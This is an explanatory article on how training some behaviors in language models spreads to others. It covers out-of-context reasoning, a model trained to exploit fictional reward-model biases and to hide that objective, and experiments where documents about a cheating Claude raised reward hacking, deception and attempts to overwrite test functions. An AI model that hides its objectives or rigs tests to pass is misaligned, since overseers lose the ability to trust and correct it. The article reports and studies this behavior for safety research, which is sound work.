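# When training on some behaviors produces others: latent objectives, broad misalignment and good traits in language models

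## Trained behaviors, untrained behaviors and the objective that may connect them

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Its developer then trains it on a much smaller set of examples to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Those examples cover only a small part of what users will later ask. Since 2023, researchers have found in a range of experiments that training on some behaviors also changes others that no example demonstrated, and that these extra behaviors can look as if they come from a single goal or character. Researchers disagree about when they actually do, and about whether developers can put the effect to good use.

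Suppose developers train a model to accept correction in every situation they thought to try, so that it stops when an engineer tells it to, reports its own errors and leaves a monitoring program running. They still need to know whether it will accept correction in situations they did not try. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behavior Anthropic wants from its Claude models, gives first priority to not undermining human oversight, even where Claude is confident in its own reasoning, because training is imperfect and may leave a model with harmful values or mistaken views. Accepting correction does little to guard against these flaws if the model does so only in the situations it was trained on.

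Training on a behavior can also carry over less than one might expect. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios in which it could reach an assigned goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. They then trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of closely similar scenarios in which the assistant always declined the unethical option. The rate of misconduct on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. In other experiments, a narrow set of examples has changed a model's conduct across unrelated subjects. So a developer cannot tell how far a behavior will spread just from the number of examples or their similarity to the test.

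### How developers train behavior

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies demonstrations, which are prompts paired with the responses the model should give, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) to make those responses more probable. The demonstrations may come from people or from another model.

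Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, without needing demonstrations. A procedure gives each response a score, called the reward, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. Reward can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally, so developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning to get the wanted behavior started.

Human raters cannot score every response in a long training run, so developers collect a sample of human ratings and train a second model, the reward model, to imitate them. The reward model's scores then serve as the reward. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) considers what happens if the reward model makes mistakes and the chatbot has learned how to exploit them. A reward-model bias is a mistake of this kind,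 in which the reward model is said to score a feature of a response higher or lower than users would want.

Preference training uses comparisons between responses. In its most common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), each training example is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, and measures the change against a frozen copy of the original model to keep the new model from drifting too far. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the model does not have to generate new responses during training.

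Synthetic documents are machine-written articles, memos and papers that resemble the text of a model's original training. Researchers use them to teach a model claims about the world. For example, a document might state that a certain chatbot always answers in German, but contain no German replies. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents taught a model facts about its intended character better than chat transcripts did. They believe this is because a model has already learned most of what it knows from documents, whereas chat training mostly shows it how to use that knowledge. They say they do not fully understand the difference, though.

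### Objectives, traits and personas

An untrained behavior is one that no training example demonstrated and that training was not meant to reward. Researchers use untrained behaviors to test what a model has learned, because trained behaviors show only that the training worked. A latent objective is a goal that the developer never set as the training target but that would explain both the trained behaviors and some untrained ones.

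*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) defines "objective" in terms of behavior, so that experiments can test for one. A model has an objective O if it behaves consistently with pursuing O across a wide variety of settings, including settings that were not part of its training. By this standard, ordinary chatbots have the objective of being helpful. The model may or may not represent O internally, and O need not be what the developer was training for. A model can also have several objectives, even conflicting ones.

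This definition lets people settle many questions by testing, without first agreeing on what goes on inside the network. But "consistently" and "a wide variety" set no threshold, so two researchers could accept all the same measurements and still disagree about whether a model that shows the behavior in a third of new settings has the objective. "Latent" also differs from "hidden", which Marks and colleagues use only for an objective that the model generally does not disclose when asked.

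A trait is a general disposition in how a model acts, such as truthfulness or caution, and need not aim at any particular outcome. A persona is a character with typical traits and ways of speaking. A single model can simulate many personas, including the helpful assistant that users meet. Anthropic suggests that a model's personas may share the same knowledge but have different objectives, so an objective found in the assistant may be missing when the model simulates another persona.

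These three ideas lead to different expectations about correction. A model with the objective of keeping people able to oversee AI systems might report that a monitoring program had crashed without being asked. A model that was only deferential might not report the crash, and might switch the program off if a stranger told it to. A model in which training had brought out the persona of a conscientious employee would probably accept correction from a manager and do other things such employees do, such as keeping careful notes. All three models could behave identically in training. Anthropic says explicitly that it does not want blind obedience, so it would care about the difference between the objective and the deferential trait.

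The same document gives an example of a rule producing an unwanted trait. Anthropic thinks that if developers trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, the model might come to treat itself as the kind of entity that puts covering itself above the needs of the person it is talking to. Anthropic presents this as a risk, based on its current understanding of how training generalizes, and reports no experiment testing it.

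### Out-of-context reasoning

A goal can connect trained behaviors with untrained ones only if the model links things it learned at different points in training, without a prompt that puts them together. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window, the text the model has in front of it. The simplest example it gives is the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers "Camilo José Cela" immediately, without writing out any steps, has presumably combined two facts internally, Swift's birth year and that year's winner. In other cases, part of the reasoning may happen during training, as the model finds a compact way to store its data.

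Evans credits Krasheninnikov and colleagues with the first use of the term "out-of-context" and a 2023 paper from his own group with the first definition. In that paper, *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, replies in German. The training data contained no replies by these seven. They then asked the model to answer as each chatbot. When they repeated a single description of each chatbot hundreds of times, the largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6%, which they did not consider a real improvement on the 2% it scored before fine-tuning. When they replaced the repeats with about 300 paraphrases of each description, accuracy rose to 17%. Larger models did better. In a harder version, the prompt named only the fictitious company behind the chatbot, so the model had to connect two documents.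 The best model scored 9% on this version.

These scores are low, and they come from models far weaker than current ones. Another experiment in the same paper offers more suggestive evidence about goals. Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, LLaMA-7B, to write film reviews. The reward was up to 1 point for positive sentiment and 10 points for writing in German, though the prompt never mentioned German. Models that had read the descriptions of Pangolin found the German bonus, and after 500 training steps they wrote in German 88% of the time. Models that had not read them never found it and settled at about a tenth of the reward, so the descriptions determined which behavior the reward could reinforce. Afterwards, though, the trained models tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. By then, the behavior that the descriptions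 had helped to start looked more like a habit than like acting as Pangolin.

The Pangolin tests go from a stated description to a behavior. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested the opposite direction by asking whether a model could infer a hidden fact from scattered clues. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometers from the unknown one, so no single distance revealed the answer. The models could then identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food at rates well above chance. Models fine-tuned only on the outcomes of single coin flips could say whether a coin was biased. Performance was unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complex hidden structures, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task used to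 compare them.

Later work has extended this from facts about cities to facts about the model itself. Evans gives the example of a model trained on risky financial choices, in data that never mentioned risk, that afterwards described itself as risk-loving. This is close to inferring a trait from one's own behavior.

Such an inference can be wrong. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that models associate concepts even when no causal link joins them, and that this single mechanism produces both the correct conclusions they draw from new facts and many of the false ones. If they are right, the mechanism does not favor the goal a developer intended over one that merely tends to occur alongside it.

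### Why trained behaviors do not settle the objective

A small calculation with invented numbers shows when it would be reasonable to infer a goal from behavior. Suppose training demonstrates up to three behaviors: stopping on request, reporting errors, and leaving the monitor on. One explanation is a set of separate habits, each with a prior probability (its probability before any evidence) of 0.1. The other is a single goal, keeping people able to correct AI systems, which has a prior of 0.01 and implies all of these behaviors. Each additional habit multiplies the prior of the first explanation by 0.1, while the prior of the goal stays at 0.01.

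| Behaviors in training | Weight of separate habits | Weight of one goal | Which is favored | Chance of a further, untrained behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | habit, 10 to 1 | about 18% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | neither | about 55% |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.01 | goal, 10 to 1 | about 92% |

The last column is based on the assumption that the next behavior is certain with the goal and that its chance stays at 0.1 without it. Increasing the number of trained behaviors from one to three makes an untrained behavior go from unlikely to very likely, even though no example of it has appeared.

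This result depends on the model having already learned, in a form it can use, that the goal implies the behaviors. Otherwise the goal doesn't predict any particular behavior, and each trained behavior multiplies its weight by 0.1, just as it does for the habits. After three behaviors, the goal has a weight of 0.00001 and the habits have 0.001, and this 100-to-1 ratio stays the same however many behaviors training adds. This is why several of the experiments teach the model facts through synthetic documents before training any behavior. When Marks and colleagues left these documents out of their experiment on reward-model biases, the behaviors they were testing for became substantially rarer.

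The calculation also doesn't identify which goal the model has. "Do whatever earns approval from the people running the training" implies the same three behaviors as the goal of supporting oversight. If the two goals start with the same prior, they stay equally probable, since both predict every training example perfectly. They predict different behavior only where accepting correction would earn no approval. A developer who never tried such a case has no evidence for choosing between them, and more training examples of the same sort do not provide any.

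Researchers also don't know whether training follows this rule. Gradient training, the standard method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce error on the current examples, and it doesn't involve listing explanations and comparing their probabilities. It might still end up favoring simple explanations that cover a lot of data, but researchers would have to show that it does.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) ran the closest test in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (abduction is inference to the best explanation). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots and then asked the model its name. It called itself Pangolin, the German-speaking chatbot, 49% of the time with no other evidence, and at least 84% of the time when the conversation already contained one or more German replies. A reasoner of the kind in the calculation would shift in the same direction.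 But the result held for only one of the three chatbots. For Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels, seeing typical replies made the model less likely to give the right name, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no such inference for any of the three.

In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues supplied the evidence through fine-tuning. Over seven rounds they trained GPT-4o on replies with a rising share of words that begin with vowels. The version that had read about Axolotl reached a share of one half after four rounds, while a version that had not read about it needed all seven, so the description made the behavior easier to train. For the first five rounds the model also called itself Axolotl more often than it had at the start. But that rate mostly fell after the second round and was below its starting level from the sixth, even as the evidence for Axolotl accumulated. The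 researchers suggest that the model may have been forgetting its earlier training. Whatever the reason, the behavior kept growing while the stated identity that should have explained it faded, which is hard to reconcile with reading the calculation as a description of training.

When untrained behaviors do appear, researchers explain them in three ways. The first explanation is that the model has learned a goal. On this view, a model trained to exploit some reward-model biases also exploits others it has only read about because it aims for a high score. The second is that training has shifted the model toward a different persona. This is a common explanation of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behavior leads to broad harmful behavior. The third and most skeptical explanation is that the change in behavior is an uneven and avoidable by-product of training,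 which depends on details of data and method and need not come from any goal or character.

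## The view that models learn the goal: the reward-model bias experiment

The best evidence for a learned goal comes from an experiment in which Marks and colleagues chose a goal in advance and then tried to train a model to have it. The goal, which they call reward-model sycophancy, is to do whatever the model believes reward models rate highly, even when it knows that users do not want it. They think a model could also acquire this goal by accident. Suppose a developer cares about R*, a perfect measure of helpful and honest replies, but can only train on R, the scores of a reward model with systematic faults. A model that knew about the faults could come to aim for high R scores while understanding that the developer had meant R*.

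Only cases where R and R* differ can show which one a model is aiming at, so Marks and colleagues built a setup with 52 known differences. They rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of them and then measured what it did with the other 5.

### Teaching the biases and rewarding most of them

All 52 biases are fictional. Among the 47 that the researchers rewarded are putting chocolate in recipes whatever the dish, naming Python variables in the camelCase style when snake_case is standard, giving whole numbers a decimal place ("August has 31.0 days"), asking German-speaking users for a tip, and following any mention of a chemical element with its atomic number. The 5 that they held out are:

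- ending a requested poem with extra rhyming lines about the poem itself
- using a color word in Spanish replies
- complimenting the user in Chinese replies
- leaving climate change out of discussions of the environment
- closing discussions of law by urging the user to call 911 if they have witnessed a crime

The list is deliberately miscellaneous. In their summary of the work, Marks and colleagues argue that the 52 behaviors are connected only by the model's knowledge that reward models score them highly. They say that if a model trained on some of the behaviors also shows the others, one can be confident that it does so to get a high score.

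Marks and colleagues ran the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. To teach it the biases, they invented a University of Oxford study that had supposedly found them in more than 500 reward models across the industry, along with replications and press coverage. The invented background stressed that users did not like the behaviors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then took one fact about one bias at a time, proposed kinds of documents that might mention it, came up with ideas for each kind, and wrote several documents per idea. This produced 522,670 documents, including paper abstracts, company memos, webinar transcripts and a food blogger's post about chocolate in fusion cooking.

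The researchers trained Haiku on this collection for one pass. This raised the average probability it gave to the correct answer on multiple-choice questions about the documents from 42% to 90%. The researchers put a short tag in front of every document so that the model would learn the facts without starting to write similar documents unprompted.

The researchers next ran supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. To produce them, they told a document-trained model to maximize its reward-model score and let it plan each reply in private notes. They then deleted the instruction and the notes, which left ordinary prompts paired with replies that often exploited a bias. They also discarded every conversation in which a held-out bias could have applied. For the color-word bias, this meant discarding every reply in Spanish. This filtering left 74,177 of 98,211 conversations, 40,901 of which exploited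 at least one bias. On average, the demonstrations exploited a given trained bias in 31% of the replies where it could have applied, so a model that copied them faithfully would average about the same rate.

In the final stage, reinforcement learning, Claude 3.6 Sonnet checked each reply for the 47 trained biases, and the reward rose with the number it found. Held-out biases did not add to the reward. This check stood in for a reward model that had the biases. The researchers did not use real reward models because those give such replies lower scores. Training lasted 100 steps, since longer runs made the replies increasingly incoherent. In the same stage, the researchers trained the model to conceal its objective, but three teams of auditors with access to the training data still found it.

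### How often the model exploited each kind of bias

Marks and colleagues measured the bias exploitation rate, which is the number of replies in which the model applied a bias divided by the number in which it could have. If 200 replies contained a recipe and 30 of those recipes included chocolate, the rate for that bias would be 15%. The researchers used everyday chat questions like those in training, again had Claude 3.6 Sonnet judge the replies, and averaged the rates within each group of biases.

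| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku before the experiment | 23% ± 2 | 17% ± 4 |
| After the documents | 21% ± 2 | 20% ± 2 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 33% ± 3 | 34% ± 3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% ± 2 | 45% ± 3 |

The starting rates are above zero because an ordinary model sometimes puts chocolate in a recipe for good reasons. Training on the documents did not clearly change the rates for either group. Once training on the demonstrations began, the held-out biases rose along with the trained ones, and they kept rising through reinforcement learning. They gained 28 points overall, far more than the margins of error, although the researchers had tried to keep every example of them out of the demonstrations and did not reward them.

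Each column is informative only in comparison with its own starting point, because the two columns average over different behaviors, some much easier than others. The last row therefore doesn't show that the model exploits untrained biases more readily than trained ones. A long Spanish reply may well contain a color word by chance, and leaving out climate change takes no effort, whereas one of the trained biases calls for two bulleted lists headed "compare" and "contrast" with equal numbers of points. The held-out average also covers only five behaviors, so a single easy one can move it a lot. The reward formula also gave more credit for the first bias in a reply than for further ones, so the pressure to apply every trained bias was weak.

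At a rate of 45%, the model also passed up more than half of its opportunities to exploit a bias, so it meets Marks and colleagues' definition of having an objective only loosely. Some of the shortfall probably reflects the training, since demonstrations that exploit a bias 31% of the time also teach a model to let most opportunities pass. Still, the model had a strengthened tendency to do what it had learned reward models rate highly, but it did not single-mindedly pursue a high score.

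### Biases announced in the prompt

Marks and colleagues claim that their model wants to do whatever reward models rate highly. Ordinary training on a reward model's scores could instead leave a model attached to the particular habits that scored well. Philosophers call the first kind of desire *de dicto*, meaning a desire for whatever fits a description, and the second *de re*, meaning a desire for the particular things that happen to fit it. For example, a diner with a *de dicto* desire to eat at the best restaurant in town will change plans when a better one opens, while a diner who wants to eat at a particular restaurant that happens to be the best will not.

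The held-out biases are only a partial test of this, because the documents had described them alongside the trained ones. So the researchers added a test with biases the model had never read about. Each prompt contained several news articles, one of which announced a newly discovered bias, followed by a question about one of the other articles. In one example, the new bias was a preference for code blocks even where they serve no purpose. When asked about a solar panel, the model put the panel's efficiency figures in a code block.

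The test used 14 such biases, including overuse of the word "riveting", references to Harry Potter, and em dashes. Five were the reverse of another bias in the set. For example, reward models scored bulleted lists higher in some prompts and lower in others. A general drift toward lists could not produce both biases.

A model might also follow the announced preference because it had become more suggestible. To control for this, Marks and colleagues ran the same test with articles that attributed the preference to mathematicians, academic reviewers, physicists or people learning English as a second language. The in-context sycophancy score is the exploitation rate for reward models minus the average rate for these four groups. For instance, a hypothetical model that followed the preference 30% of the time for reward models and 20% on average for the other groups would score 10 points. They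 also tested articles that attributed the preference to chatbot users, but left these out of the average because a chatbot should give users' preferences special weight.

The score was close to zero for the original Haiku and for the model that had only read the documents, and it rose during both later stages. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which later repeated the experiment on another model, puts the increase for Haiku at 11 percentage points. Taken alone, the increase is good evidence for the *de dicto* reading, because neither the documents nor the reward had connected reward models with the word "riveting".

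However, the control weakens this evidence. Marks and colleagues repeated the procedure without the documents to see what they contributed. This model's in-context score also rose, although by less on average. The researchers say the reason is unclear. They suggest that long fine-tuning may degrade answers in general, but say this would not explain a larger effect for reward models than for mathematicians.

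One possibility is that the fine-tuning data still contained some discussion of reward models. In 44 of about 70,000 demonstrations, the researchers had failed to remove the markup around the private notes where the model had planned how to raise its score. Marks and colleagues do not report testing whether so few examples could matter. Rewarding 47 strange habits may also teach a model some deference to reward models even without the documents, since any recent language model's original training will have included text about reward models. That would fit the view that models learn goals, but the in-context result would then be weak evidence about the effect of the documents.

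### What the documents and demonstrations contributed

The same ablation's result is much clearer for the held-out biases. Without the documents, the rate rose only from 17% (± 4) to 20% (± 2), compared with 17% to 45% in the full procedure, so about 25 points of the 28-point rise depended on the documents.

The model trained on the same habits but without the documents hardly acquired the held-out ones. This rules out the simplest rival explanation, that practice with many odd habits makes a model odd in general. That explanation was reasonable to suspect because several of the trained biases add an irrelevant remark at the end of a reply, such as a film recommendation or a reminder to vote, and two of the held-out ones, the closing rhyme and the advice to call 911, look rather similar.

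The comparison is imperfect because the model without documents also learned the trained biases less well, and behavior that a model has barely learned may have less chance to spread. The result doesn't depend only on the original choice of held-out biases, however. Marks and colleagues ran the procedure with two other sets of five, and in both runs the held-out rate rose with the documents and fell without them. Across all three runs, they held out 12 different biases, including asking for a tip in German and overusing exclamation points in Portuguese.

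Contamination is a more serious objection. Marks and colleagues checked some of the demonstrations and found a small number that showed a held-out bias their filter had missed. A model trained on documents saying that reward models favor color words in Spanish might need only a few such examples to learn the behavior, while a model without that training might learn nothing from them. This could produce the observed difference without either model inferring anything from the trained biases. The researchers say they cannot rule out that contamination explains at least part of the result.

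They therefore ran another ablation that skipped the demonstrations and went directly from the documents to reinforcement learning. To make this work, they left out the document tag, because a model trained with it exploited any bias so rarely that the reward had almost nothing to reinforce. They also removed the reward for concealment, and stopped after 75 steps because the replies were degrading faster. Exploitation of the held-out biases and the in-context score both still rose, so stray demonstrations cannot be necessary for the effect.

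This run also answers a concern about the demonstrations. The model that wrote them had been explicitly instructed to maximize its reward-model score. Deleting the instruction afterwards does not remove every trace of it from the replies, so a model trained on them might learn to behave as if it had received the same instruction. The goal would then have come from the researchers. This run used no demonstrations, so no such instruction shaped its training data.

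But the researchers did not filter held-out biases out of the reinforcement learning, so the reward could have increased those biases directly if the model already tended to show them together with the trained ones. Reinforcement learning strengthens everything in a high-scoring reply, including parts that did not raise the score. If a Spanish reply quoted a country's population, which is a trained bias, and also mentioned a blue sky, training would strengthen the use of the color word too. Over many replies, this favors color words only if they appear more often in high-scoring replies than in low-scoring ones.

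Marks and colleagues think that if there was such a tendency, it probably arose because the model connects both kinds of bias with pleasing reward models. Most of the documents discussed a single bias, so the model is unlikely to have linked two biases by reading about them together. On this account, the correlation is itself a sign of the goal, and the reward only amplified it. A more mundane explanation is length, since a longer reply has more room for both a trained bias and a color word. But length could not explain all five held-out biases, because one of them is to leave climate change out of discussions of the environment, and a longer discussion gives the model more chances to mention it. Repeating the experiment without any replies in which a held-out bias could apply, in reinforcement learning as well as in the demonstrations, would settle the question more directly.

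### Whether the model inferred the goal or read about it

The ablations show that the documents mattered, but not what the model learned from them, because the documents did more than list what reward models rate highly. The background that Claude 3.5 Sonnet received for every document claimed that language models learn in practice to exploit reward-model errors and end up behaving in ways that people do not prefer. It also described a follow-up study of how language models explain these behaviors when asked, which assumes that the models behave this way, and mentioned a late-night television segment in which AI assistants produced increasingly inappropriate chocolate recipes. One of the finished documents reports that AI coding tools consistently suggest camelCase names to Python programmers.

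This allows a different explanation of the held-out biases. The model may have learned that language models do these 52 things and that it is a language model, rather than learning to aim at a high score. Training on 47 of the behaviors would then confirm to the model that it is the sort of AI the documents describe, and it would adopt the other 5 because the documents describe them too. Similarly, the models in the Pangolin experiment answered in German after reading about a chatbot that does. This explanation predicts both the rise in the held-out biases and its dependence on the documents, so the main results cannot distinguish it from the view that the model learned a goal. It is close to the persona explanation.

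The document tag provides some evidence about imitation. Training on the documents alone left the held-out rate at 20% when the tag was used, not clearly different from where it began, but Marks and colleagues add in a footnote that it did increase exploitation when the tag was left out. Nobody had yet rewarded the model for any of these behaviors. Haiku also does not seem to have already had the goal of pleasing reward models and merely lacked the information to do so, since its in-context score was near zero before the experiment. The plainest explanation is that the model began to imitate the AI systems described in the documents.

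Other work confirms that training on documents can be enough to change behavior. *AuditBench* is a collection of 56 models with concealed behaviors, built for testing auditing methods. It instills each of 14 behaviors through either example conversations or synthetic documents. Anthropic reports that every model showed its behavior above baseline. For half of the models, documents were the only training meant to produce the behavior.

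Imitation of a fixed list cannot explain the in-context test, because no document described AI systems that overuse "riveting". A looser kind of imitation could explain it, since the documents portray language models as systems that learn to exploit whatever errors their reward models make, and a model that copied this portrait would look for new errors too. By the behavioral definition that Marks and colleagues use, a model that did so consistently would have the objective. The dispute would then be about how the model acquired it.

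The difference between the two accounts still matters to a developer because they predict different behavior after training on other data. If the documents described the same 52 biases but also said that language models never pick up 5 of them, a model that imitates what it has read about AI should leave those 5 alone. A model that aims for a high score should exploit them, since it has learned that they raise its score. Marks and colleagues do not report running this experiment.

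The researchers list as a significant limitation that the documents openly discussed the objective. They expect real objectives to arise from a mixture of original training and fine-tuning, perhaps without any text ever stating them. In the experiment, the model had read that a certain kind of score exists, which behaviors raise it, and that models like itself pursue it. Training on 47 of the behaviors was then enough to make it show more of the others. The experiment didn't test whether a model would arrive at such a goal when no text connects the behaviors, which someone worried about accidental goals would also want to know. The setup is still partly realistic, because developers train new models on public writing, which includes a good deal about reward models and their faults.

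A model that does aim at reward may value it for its own sake or as a means to something else. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* singles out the second possibility, instrumental reward-seeking, in which a model reasons that pleasing its overseers now will help it accomplish another goal later. The essay considers this the strongest case for expecting reward-seeking to make a model harder to correct through further training. Both kinds of model would produce the same exploitation rates, so those rates can't distinguish between them.

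### The same documents with a different model

In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They used the same documents without the tag and replaced both later stages with preference training (DPO). For each prompt, they generated four replies with an instruction to maximize the reward-model score and two without it. They scored each reply by the number of biases it exploited, and paired the two highest-scoring replies with the two lowest. They count 51 biases, 46 trained and 5 held out, while Marks and colleagues count 52. The extra one is apparently the bias about concealment, which Sheshadri and colleagues handled in a separate stage.

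To measure the effect, they wrote 100 questions for each of ten biases, five trained and five held out, choosing questions where exploiting the bias would be obviously out of place. For the chocolate bias, they included questions about hummus and martinis. Preference training increased exploitation of both the trained and the held-out biases. The central finding therefore holds for another developer's model and another training method, though the documents were the same.

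By contrast, supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring replies alone made the model exploit the trained biases more, but the held-out ones less than it had after training on the documents. In the corresponding stage of Marks and colleagues' experiment, the held-out rate instead rose from 20% to 34%. The missing tag may have contributed to this difference, since training on documents without it can itself raise exploitation, so the held-out rate starts higher and can fall further.

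Sheshadri and colleagues suggest a flaw in their filter as one possible explanation, though they did not test it by repairing the filter. The filter was supposed to remove every conversation in which a held-out bias could apply, but it may have been better at detecting replies that used a bias than replies that missed a chance to use one. Some Spanish replies without a color word would then have stayed in the data, and a model that imitates complete replies would learn from them to leave color words out. In preference training, a pair of replies that both lack a color word teaches the model nothing about color words, leaving only the contrast between exploiting biases and not exploiting them.

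If they are right, a handful of counterexamples was enough to stop the supposed goal from spreading to new cases. That makes the goal look fragile, which fits the skeptical view that such effects depend on details of data and method. The way they built their pairs also raises the worry about instructions again. The high-scoring replies would mostly have come from a model instructed to maximize its score, and the low-scoring ones from a model without that instruction, so preference training may have taught Llama to behave as if the instruction were always present. Marks and colleagues could answer this worry with their run without demonstrations, but the replication has no equivalent.

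Llama's result on the in-context test was also weaker. After training, it exploited newly announced reward-model biases only slightly more than the same preferences attributed to other groups, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The claim that a model will do whatever reward models like, including biases introduced only in the prompt, therefore rests mainly on Haiku, whose version without documents showed an unexplained rise.

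Both teams also looked for a connection inside the network, using sparse autoencoders. These tools split a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret from the text that activates them. In Haiku, Marks and colleagues found features that are active both when the documents discuss reward-model biases and when the model exploits one. They then strengthened and weakened individual features to measure how much each changed the probability of a given behavior. Among about a million features, one related to reward-model biases had the 5th-largest effect on adding chocolate to an omelette. For held-out behaviors, the highest-ranked such feature was 8th for the closing rhyme, 3rd for a compliment in Chinese and 30th for color words in Spanish.

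This is the most direct evidence that the model's knowledge about reward models contributes to behaviors that nobody trained. But it comes from one example of each behavior, and the researchers chose the test settings after seeing which ones worked. In some cases, strengthening the feature made the behavior less likely, and they do not yet know why.

Sheshadri and colleagues examined Llama with a sparse autoencoder that Goodfire had trained on the original model, which had never seen the documents about the biases. One of its features was active both on those documents and at the points in a reply where the model exploited a bias. They take this as a sign that the different behaviors share a mechanism. But the five behaviors they list for this feature were all trained: quoting populations, adding decimal places, recommending films, encouraging people to vote, and setting out comparisons as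 two lists. In the original model, the feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and also to writing about machine learning. They report no test of whether changing the feature changes the behavior.

The way test models are built is another, more general reason for caution about this kind of internal evidence. Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues note in *The Model Organism Lottery* that researchers usually add the behavior after the main training, which recent work suggests may make it unrealistically easy to find inside the network. Haiku and Llama both learned about the biases this way, from one concentrated block of documents at the end of their training. A goal formed gradually from scattered text might leave no feature as easy to recognize.

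## Other experiments in which models acted on a goal or identity they had inferred

The results of the reward-model experiment could mean that the model aimed at a high score or that it imitated the AI systems it had read about. Several other experiments offer evidence on which explanation is right. In some, researchers only gave a model a description of itself, or trained it on harmless answers that hinted at an identity. In another, they gave the model no goal and tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning had produced one.

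### Documents that describe a model as a cheat

Marks and colleagues taught their model about the biases and also rewarded it for exploiting them. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training on documents without rewarding the behavior. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that violates the intent of a request, for example by rigging the tests that check a program instead of writing a program that works.

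Researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents. In the first, Claude aims to maximize its reward above all else, and it reward hacks whenever it can. In the second, Claude aims to fulfill the user's intent, and it never reward hacks. Both sets discuss reward hacking in general terms without demonstrating it. The researchers then trained several Anthropic models on one set or the other. These models had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as assistants.

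The main test used tasks that encouraged cutting corners, such as writing a glowing technical review of a phone from its specifications. Another model judged whether the review exaggerated the phone's features or played down its problems. Some criteria were vague enough that even a well-behaved model would occasionally meet them, so the starting rates were above zero.

| Model | Before the documents | After documents where Claude cheats | After documents where Claude never cheats |
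|---|---|---|---|
| "XL", from an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The two sets use words about reward hacking and machine learning about equally often, so each serves as a control for the other. If exposure to the topic were enough to change the models, both sets should have changed them in the same way. The first set was larger, at about 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) against 92 million, but most of the change happened within the first 59 million. The pattern did not hold for every model. The "L" model did not cheat more after reading that Claude cheats, which Hu and colleagues cannot explain. The small "S" model did not cheat less after reading the opposite documents, perhaps because it often failed to stay on task.

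The documents also affected more serious behavior, at very low rates. After brief reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of answers, the Haiku model trained on documents about a cheating Claude was more deceptive and agreed more with users' political views. In Python exercises, it tried to overwrite the function that tested its code in 0.09% of cases, and it was the only model that ever succeeded. The model trained without documents tried in 0.02% of cases, and the model trained on the opposite set tried in 0.01%.

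Hu and colleagues removed most of this effect with more realistic training, using either supervised fine-tuning on conversations or reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless replies. Attempts to overwrite the tests fell to zero or close to it. The increase in deception also disappeared, except under one version of the reinforcement learning, where the rate was 1.5% compared with 0.1%. Milder reward hacking stayed slightly higher after every kind of training, though some differences may be noise. Developers normally apply both in sequence, which the researchers expect would remove more of the effect.

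The documents could still affect the models' behavior after their visible effect had gone. In a further experiment, all the models showed little sign of reasoning about reward after supervised training for helpfulness. The researchers then trained them in an environment that rewarded both honest solutions and cheating. All of them cheated more, but those previously trained on documents about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the rest. In the Pangolin film-review experiment, too, a description used in earlier training affected the behavior that reinforcement learning later brought out.

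It is hard to say whether these models had acquired a goal, because the documents attributed both the goal and the cheating to Claude by name. A model that had learned only that Claude cheats would also cheat more, even without a goal of maximizing reward. The documents about an honest Claude also claimed that following the user's intent is the most efficient way to maximize reward. After training on them, the XL model reasoned about reward in 2.2% of its responses, up from 0.5%, but cheated less. This fits the goal explanation, since a model that aimed to maximize reward and had learned that honest work earns it would do both. But the same documents also claimed that Claude never cheats, so imitation alone could explain the drop in cheating.

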